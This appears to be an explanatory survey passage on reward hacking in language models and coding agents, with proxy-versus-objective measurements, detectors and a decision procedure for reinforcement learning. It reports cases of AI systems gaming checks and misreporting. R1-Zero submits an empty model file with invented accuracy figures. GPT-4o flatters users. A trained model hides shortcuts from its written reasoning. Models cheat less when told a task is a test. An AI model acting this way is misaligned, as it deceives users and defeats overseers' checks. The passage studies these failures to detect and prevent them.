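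## Recorded cases in language models and coding agents

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for passing automated tests, and people then reject much of the code it writes. The tests may always have been a poor measure of code quality, for human programmers as well as for the agent. Or training may have taught the agent to pass them in ways that no longer produce good code. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring both the proxy (passing tests) and the true objective (good code) before and after training.

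For example, an agent might start by passing the tests on 40 per cent of its tasks and writing acceptable code on 30 per cent. If training raises these figures to 60 and 35, the tests overstate the agent's performance by more than before, but its code has still improved. If the figures become 60 and 25, training has made the code worse.

Published cases rarely include all four numbers, and they differ in how much they reveal about training:

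| Case | Intended result | Measured stand-in | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Code that a project's maintainers accept | Automated tests | None, because the studies compare finished models |
| Multi-step computer work | Doing each step as instructed | Checks on the files produced | Two related models with different training |
| ChatGPT's tone | Helpful and honest answers | Several signals, including users' ratings | One update that changed several things at once |
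| Factual questions | Right answers, and an admission when the model doesn't know | Share of right answers | A calculation, and tests of finished models |
| Written reasoning | Fewer shortcuts | Fewer mentions of shortcuts | A training run and a comparison run |

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such failures all arise because any reward compresses what people want into a simple score, whether it comes from human ratings, another model or an automatic check.

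### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated tests with reviewers' judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) from two large open-source projects. METR scored the model's code with tests that the projects' programmers had written for the same issues and that the model couldn't see. The code passed on 38 per cent of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

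METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could merge, or adopt, as it stood. Eleven of the 15 had also failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence of whether code that passes is good enough to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes each on average, compared with the 1.3 hours that a typical issue had taken a human programmer. Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, all four in a sample this size would fall short about one time in sixteen.

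METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Out of 95 issues, the weakest model passed the tests on 30 and the strongest on 63.

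To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34 per cent of the time scores 50. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR says that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

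The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good code equally often whoever wrote it. If some of them recognised the human changes from having seen them before, the true approval rate for human work would be below 68 per cent, and the adjusted gap would be too large. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. However, METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing attempts from 2025.

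Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the issue. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests from a project's history can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed attempts that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one.

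These results don't show that training on tests made the code worse. METR compared finished models, and the newer ones had both higher test scores and higher acceptance. Acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that had led the field at release, the gap was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

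The gap still matters to anyone who plans to use such tests as a reward, because the changes the maintainers rejected would receive the full reward.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Comparing models that started out the same is a more direct way to study training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 largely on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone.

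Both models worked on tasks with several steps, such as finding the cause of a fault in a long log. The instructions told them to complete the task and mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. Shortcuts were possible because the models could read the answers and checking programs, as they can in many public benchmarks. A set of fixed rules flagged shortcuts in the record of every command. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with the flag in three, and found no shortcuts in 50 unflagged runs.

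V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). In one case, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. This is reward hacking, since the user got no model.

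Other flagged runs are harder to classify. OpenAI's o3, one of 11 other models in the study, had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file that already contained the answer and copied it. The answer was correct, which would satisfy a user who wanted only the records, but not one who wanted a method that would also work on later logs.

Thaman therefore scores correctness separately from shortcuts, by recomputing the results where the model can't reach them. R1-Zero took far more shortcuts than V3 but completed slightly more tasks correctly, 81.2 per cent against 77.8 per cent. The comparison shows no overall loss if people want only a correct result, but there is a loss if they also care how the model got there or can't recompute the answer themselves.

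Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence of an association but does not attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone. The two models differ in all their training after the initial stage. DeepSeek reports that V3's training also included some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was not trained on the worked examples of good answers that V3 learned from. Either the additional reinforcement learning or the missing examples could explain the gap. Separating these effects would require training one model on the examples, then testing it before and after reinforcement learning.

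Results from other companies show the same pattern but have the same weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.8 per cent for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning but was also newer and more capable. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high rate. Thaman recorded no shortcuts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard tasks, although their training includes it.

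Some of the reported rates are also inconsistent with the number of steps. Thaman used ten versions of each of four kinds of task, with six steps in each version, or 60 steps per kind. One shortcut in 60 steps is 1.7 per cent, yet the reported rates for V3 on the four kinds of task are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. A small counting error would not eliminate the overall gap, but the claim that it appeared in all four kinds of task deserves less weight until someone explains those rates.

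The rate of shortcuts in the study depended heavily on the task. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the checking programs, shortcuts across all the models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of correct results barely changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). The models could evidently do most of the work without shortcuts. Harder versions of the tasks roughly doubled the number of operations in a typical solution without shortcuts, from 12 to 23, and shortcuts became more common for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8 per cent, though the second rise is small enough that it could be due to chance.

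### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

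A useful signal can lead training to favour flattery if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is the main signal plus w times the ratings, the candid answer gets 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.9w. The candid answer gets the higher reward when w is below 0.5. When w is above 0.5, the flattering answer does, even though the main signal still scores it lower.

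Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, including on its behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. In live tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and the concerns of a few staff, and it released the update.

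The live test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If training makes a model better at earning approval, a test that counts approval will favour the new model whether or not its answers are better. Only the specialists could notice the difference between more approval and better answers, because they compared the answers with what OpenAI wanted from the model.

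The timing of the feedback mattered too. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users rate an answer when they read it, but someone who quits a job on the model's encouragement finds out months later whether the advice was good, when nobody asks them to rate it.

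Training almost certainly caused the change in behaviour, since the previous version flattered people less and OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring it. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect.

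### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering "I don't know" earns the same as being wrong. If a model thinks its best answer has probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

Reinforcement learning on this score would gradually remove admissions of ignorance. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, admitting ignorance eight times and guessing twice, and one guess is right. The average reward is 0.1. If the algorithm subtracts this average as a baseline, the right guess gets 0.9, and the wrong guess and every admission get −0.1. Training then makes the right guess more common and penalizes each admission as much as the wrong guess.

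A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. With 3 points the threshold is 75 per cent, and with 9 points it is 90 per cent. A designer who wants a threshold t can set k = t/(1 − t). Partial credit for admitting ignorance works in the same way. If it earns c points, the threshold becomes (c + k)/(1 + k), so 0.25 points for an admission and no penalty for errors gives a threshold of 25 per cent.

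The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong suggestion does little harm to someone trying to remember the name of a film, but a nurse checking a dose may want an answer only if it is almost certain, so a single penalty for wrong answers can't suit both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from OpenAI, suggests stating the threshold in the question's instructions. A penalty also works as intended only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 95 per cent confident in answers that are right half the time will still answer at a threshold of 90 per cent, though the penalties it receives in training should lower its confidence.

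The analysis blames widely used benchmarks, most of which mark answers simply as right or wrong, for rewarding models that guess. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini, though it makes almost three times as many mistakes. A penalty of just 0.05 points per mistake reverses the order, with o4-mini scoring 20.3 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

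One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model didn't get right and find the share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. That share was 99 per cent for o4-mini and 33 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

These rates don't account for how many questions each model gets right. A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest gets 12 per cent of all questions wrong. One that gets 40 per cent right and guesses on 25 per cent of the rest gets 15 per cent wrong, despite its lower guessing rate.

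We also can't tell from the rates how each company rewarded its model. Marking answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing, but guessing has other causes. Language models first learn by predicting text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage alone produces confident mistakes about facts that appear only once in the data, such as an obscure person's birthday. The models also differ in their training data and in what later training taught them about expressing doubt. Testing the effect of marking directly would require training copies of one model under different marking schemes and comparing how often they guess.

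### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that takes a shortcut often describes it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines the effects of accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but training could also avoid it by teaching the model not to mention them.

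*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage in which Google reports results from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

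If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the features track the number of shortcuts exactly, it would have taken 1,260 at the end. The number it left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to 459, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801. That is a fall of about 10 per cent, far less than the 61 per cent fall in the terms. The model may have mentioned shortcuts briefly where it used to discuss them at length. Anyone who judged the run by the words alone would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common.

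This case has better evidence about training than the others because Google ran a comparison. In a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison covers only mentions, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in signs of shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. Google also compared only one pair of small runs, and other models might respond less strongly.

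### What collections of cases can show about frequency

The best-known example of reward hacking is much older than these. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but its reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

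*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, scientists describe the events publicly for the first time. The rest come from papers, interviews and similar sources, sometimes with further details from the researchers. In one account, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to make it look as if it had succeeded. In another, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that watching players thought was the operator's mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

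First-hand accounts like these establish that something happened and often explain how. They can't show how frequently it happens, because nobody knows how many projects they came from. The 26 cases would be 2.6 per cent of 1,000 comparable projects, but 0.026 per cent of 100,000. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI" and that models trained by reinforcement learning are exceptionally prone to exploiting their objectives. Both conclusions may be true, but these cases aren't evidence for either.

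An account reaches the collection only if somebody noticed the behaviour, found it striking and took the trouble to report it. The collection therefore omits uneventful training runs, but it also omits failures that nobody noticed or that seemed too dull to report, such as a summariser that slowly learns to write longer answers. Dharna and colleagues also mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. That keeps the collection closer to ordinary research but doesn't remove the bias toward memorable cases.

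Benchmarks have a known number of attempts, but the hacking rates they report depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) starts from 89 computer tasks and counts a hack only when an agent opens a particular folder. Every recorded case is therefore real, but other kinds of cheating are not counted, so the rates are a lower bound.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative tests from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts over a whole set of tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so 34 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a line was added saying the task was part of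 a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent).

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have improved their rewards and training, or the models may have become better at recognising tests, in which case their behaviour in ordinary use may have changed much less. Even a perfectly measured cheating rate for one released model wouldn't show how often training on a proxy goes wrong, because developers discard or repair many failures before release. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of training projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

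## Detecting divergence and deciding whether to use reinforcement learning

Nobody knows how often training on a proxy goes wrong across all projects, but a team can check for this in its own project. To do so, it needs a held-out evaluation that measures the true objective, or something closer to it than the reward, and is never used in training.

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer customers' questions. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 10, and the grade is the reward. The company wants the answers to solve customers' problems, so it also asks support specialists to judge whether each answer in a sample would do so.

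### Running a held-out evaluation

The specialists should mark answers from before training as well as during it, without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. It helps to mix in some answers they marked months ago. If those now get different verdicts, the specialists' standards have changed, so a shift in their verdicts on newer answers may not mean that the model has changed.

Large changes are hard to detect in small samples. If 70 per cent of answers pass and the specialists mark 200 answers from each of two versions, the difference between the pass rates has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a fall of 8 points could easily be chance. Putting the same 200 questions to both versions is more precise, because only the questions whose verdict changes add noise. If the verdict changes on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error drops to about 2.2 points.

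Deciding how often to check is harder. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a model to gain administrator rights on test machines and testing it with 100 held-out attempts after every 100 training steps. Held-out success eventually fell under all four rewards tested, while success on the training tasks stayed high. A single check at the end of training would have missed the better, earlier versions of the model.

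A team can't simply copy a stopping point from an earlier run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited one. That step varied between runs with identical settings. It came earlier when the model made more attempts at each question, but a model that cheated more at the start didn't always reach it sooner. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of a small model, predicted the typical step for a larger model with an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator works only for cheating that the team already knows how to recognise. A simpler precaution is to call in the specialists whenever the reward has risen by a set amount, however many steps that took.

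The company should review two samples of answers, a random one to estimate the pass rate and one from the top scorers to look for faults. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which training makes more common. A random sample of 200 answers contains only about two from the top 1 per cent. The company should also report the two pass rates separately. If 80 per cent of 150 random answers pass but only 40 per cent of 50 top scorers do, the combined figure of 70 per cent describes neither group and hides the fact that the answers the grader scores highest are worse than average.

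### Reading the two scores

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) contains a clear case of divergence. A model trained on medical questions with a rubric as its reward at first improved on both the proxy and an independent "gold" score. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising proxy score with falling independent results as the working sign of over-optimisation. The size of the gap between the two scores is a poor substitute, because it depends on the proxy's units and where its scale starts. Suppose the support model's average grade rises from 6 to 8 while the specialists' pass rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent. If the company divides the grades by ten, the proxy starts level with the pass rate and ends 10 points above it. But if the grader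 never gives less than 5, the company might reasonably count 5 as zero, which turns the grades into 20 and 60 per cent. The proxy then starts 40 points below the pass rate and ends 10 points below it. The same answers therefore give a gap that grows on one scale and shrinks on the other. Even on a shared scale, the gap can widen while both scores improve. Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately.

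Sometimes the reward rises while the objective stays about the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one of them, weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected held-out accuracy, so those points were not evidence of progress.

One low reading isn't enough to end a run. The company could decide in advance to pause when the pass rate falls two standard errors below an earlier reading, have the specialists mark a fresh sample, and go back to the earlier version if the fall persists.

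### How the held-out score becomes another proxy

A team that uses the held-out score to choose between training runs, or between saved versions of one run, is optimising that score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true pass rate of 70 per cent, and the specialists mark 100 different answers from each. The best version will score about 79 per cent by luck alone, or about 73 per cent if the specialists mark 1,000 answers from each.

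In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score on that set was higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions, by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed this bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

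The bias has one useful side effect. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) points out that a lucky score for the current version raises the score its replacement must beat, which guards against false upgrades. But the lucky score can also block a version that is better.

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a fault in the measure. If the specialists tend to pass confident answers, choosing the model with the highest pass rate favours confident models, however many answers the specialists mark. Wahi describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but didn't improve the system's precision in finding defects. Testing new questions with the same judge wouldn't have revealed this, but using a different judge might have.

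The company therefore needs a final set of questions, preferably with different specialists, that it uses once, after choosing a version. If the company trains further because of a bad result, that set has become part of development and the company needs another.

### Automatic detectors

Expert review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for reward hacking. An evaluator stress test checks whether a grader's scores depend more on style or content. The tester changes an answer's formatting or wording but keeps its content, then changes the content but keeps the style. If the score depends more on style, the model has probably learned to game the grader. In trials on 1,200 answers that people had labelled, about 74 per cent of the alarms were correct, and the tests caught about 79 per cent of the gaming. The tester has to confirm that each rewording kept the meaning and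 design new changes for each kind of task. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps lost 43 per cent of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating by coding agents: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language-model judges. On 145 problems, six solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of those six were honest attempts, and three other solutions that relied on crude shortcuts passed every test. The judges did better, and on problems with clear answers, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case of cheating. But there were only 12 known cases, and people didn't read most of the solutions that the judges had cleared.

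Longer records are harder to judge. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built 517 coding transcripts, about half of them containing hacks. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, the best model scored 45 per cent when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 per cent when it compared several. A language model wrote the hacks on request, so detection rates may differ for hacks that arise in training.

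Cost is another obstacle, since a large training run produces millions of transcripts to check. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on a laptop to detect hacks at roughly a ten-thousandth of the price of a leading model. It caught 83 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other transcripts. That false-alarm rate is a problem when hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks, the detector catches 83 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so about six alarms in seven are wrong.

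The detector also depends on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning, the detector caught only 9 per cent of hacks, and a version trained on actions alone caught 23 per cent. A team that put such a detector into the reward might well teach the model to evade it, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), looked for signs that appear before cheating begins. They trained coding models on tests with three known loopholes and held out a complete set of tests. In the main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

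At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it would pass them. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which the model's replies clearly show that it understood all three points. The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the model was cheating on a quarter of its attempts. Among checkpoints where the model cheated on less than 5 per cent of attempts, those with high PRIME scores were followed 20 steps later by cheating on 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 5 per cent for those with low scores.

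The warning came some 24 steps after the true pass rate had peaked, so it is less early than it sounds. A team that had the resources to run the complete tests regularly might have noticed the decline just as soon. The method is more attractive when the true objective takes a lot of resources to measure, but it still requires a collection of known cheats. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs and didn't test it as an alarm on new ones.

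When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent of attempts within 20 steps, but the PRIME score hardly changed. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. A team that finds and fixes a loophole halfway through a run is therefore probably better off restarting from an early checkpoint than carrying on.

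### How strongly each option optimises the proxy

Reinforcement learning is only one way to use an imperfect score. Another is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and a grader picks the one with the highest score. This still optimises the proxy, even though the model doesn't change.

Wahi gives an example with five possible answers. The most common is worthless. The best, with a true value of 0.9, appears 16 per cent of the time. Two rare answers are poor, but the proxy scores them highest. The averages for different values of n follow from these probabilities:

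| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Eight answers usually include a good one for the grader to pick and seldom include the rarest bad one, but 256 nearly always include a bad answer that the grader overrates. Even a small n can lower the true value. If the proxy instead overrates the most common answer, choosing between just two answers lowers the true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

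Real systems behave similarly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school maths problems rising and then falling as n grows, and proposes a more cautious selection rule that avoids the fall. However, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that softer selection, which doesn't always take the top scorer, helped only modestly for robots choosing among 75 candidate actions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to choose n using a single batch of outputs whose true reward is known.

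With best-of-n, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight answers and 4.5 for 256. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the team imposes one. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), earlier work found that best-of-n often performs better than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. But best-of-n costs n times as much for every answer the company sends, whereas training is a one-time cost.

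Supervised training on good examples does not directly optimise the proxy, because the model learns to imitate what experts wrote. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) describes it as stable but poorly suited to using feedback from a reward, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports a consistent finding that it generalises less well than reinforcement learning. If the team uses the proxy to select the examples, training again favours outputs that score well on the proxy, because the model imitates the highest-scoring of n outputs.

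Preference-based training uses people's choices between pairs of answers. In direct preference optimisation, the model learns from those choices without a separate reward model. The trained model still reflects what the raters like, which may include flattery. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the gain in true reward from a learned reward model grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds slightly less than the one before.

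A team that chooses reinforcement learning can limit the training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector was triggered worked better than a KL penalty, in an experiment with one small model, judged by GPT-4. The effect of adding measures to the reward is less predictable. In the experiment with administrator rights, a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered final held-out success by 8 points in each of two comparisons. Together, those results are about two standard errors from no effect.

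| Option | Pressure on the proxy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | Existing faults remain |
| Supervised training on good examples | None, unless the proxy chose the examples | Experts' time, and weaker results on unfamiliar tasks |
| Preference-based training | Moderate, towards what raters like | Many human comparisons |
| Choosing among several outputs | Grows with the number of outputs | Extra computing for every answer |
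| Reinforcement learning with a stopping rule | Moderate to strong, until the stop | Training and repeated expert review |
| Reinforcement learning with added measures or constraints | Strong, on the combined reward | Designing and checking every addition |

### When an imperfect proxy is worth using

Refusing to train on a proxy also has a downside. If the support model solves 60 per cent of problems and a limited run would probably raise that to 70, waiting for a perfect measure leaves ten customers in every hundred with a problem the company could have solved. Keeping the present system doesn't avoid proxies either, because somebody chose it using an imperfect measure.

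Many errors in a reward do little damage. Suppose an automatic checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, J is 0.7, and training still favours right answers, but less strongly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that random errors mainly slow learning when J is above zero and reverse it when J is below zero. In the coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), average results stayed within 1 percentage point of error-free training at noise rates up to 20 per cent, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

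*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim. It argues that many of the supposedly wrong labels in one influential experiment were correct, and that real checkers repeat the same mistakes rather than erring at random. Gupta and Joshi explain most of the conflicting results by whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they cite, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A checker that is wrong at random on one answer in five may therefore provide a better reward than one with a single loophole that always works.

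Error rates measured before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. The case for using an imperfect proxy is therefore strongest when the team can keep measuring its error rates and undo the training if they rise.

### A decision procedure

A team can settle the matter by working through fidelity, delay, strength of optimisation, cost of error and ability to audit, in that order.

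The team assesses fidelity first because no later step can repair a reward for the wrong thing. It asks whether the check is the objective itself and, if not, whether the model could learn to exploit the check's errors. To assess delay, the team counts the rounds of learning and the informative outcomes that fit into the project. If there are too few, it needs a measurement that is available earlier, and it must assess that measurement's fidelity from scratch.

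It should then choose the weakest optimisation that would bring a worthwhile improvement. Best-of-n is easy to try. The support company could have its specialists compare the answer the grader scores highest out of four with an ordinary answer to the same question. If they see no difference, the grader isn't identifying better answers, and reinforcement learning against it would do little to improve them.

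The team should consider possible harm from errors together with its ability to audit the model, estimating how much harm a bad version could do before anyone noticed and whether the team could reverse it. If the harm would be serious and the team couldn't detect it in time, it shouldn't train on the proxy, however well the proxy has correlated with the objective so far.

| | Proving formal statements | Maintaining software | Tutoring for exams a year away |
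|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Exact for the given statement | Partial | Weak for early quizzes |
| Delay | Seconds | Minutes for tests, months for maintainability | A year |
| Cost of error | Low | Low if people review changes, high if not | High, since pupils can't repeat the year |
| Ability to audit | Good | Good but expensive | Poor within the year |
| Choice | Strong reinforcement learning | Limited reinforcement learning with a stopping rule | Supervised or preference-based training, then a trial |

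For formal proofs, the team can optimise as hard as it likes, provided that the model can't alter the checker or add assumptions. People should check any translation from ordinary language into formal statements, and the reward shouldn't depend on that translation. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong. If one model were trained to both translate and prove for a single reward, it could learn to produce statements that are easy to prove.

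The decision is less clear for software maintenance. Tests give quick and useful feedback, but METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. Gupta and Joshi also cite an attack in which known-incorrect changes passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks tried. Asking a language model to repair the tests isn't reliable, since 61.9 per cent of the repaired tests it wrote in the same study rejected the correct solution.

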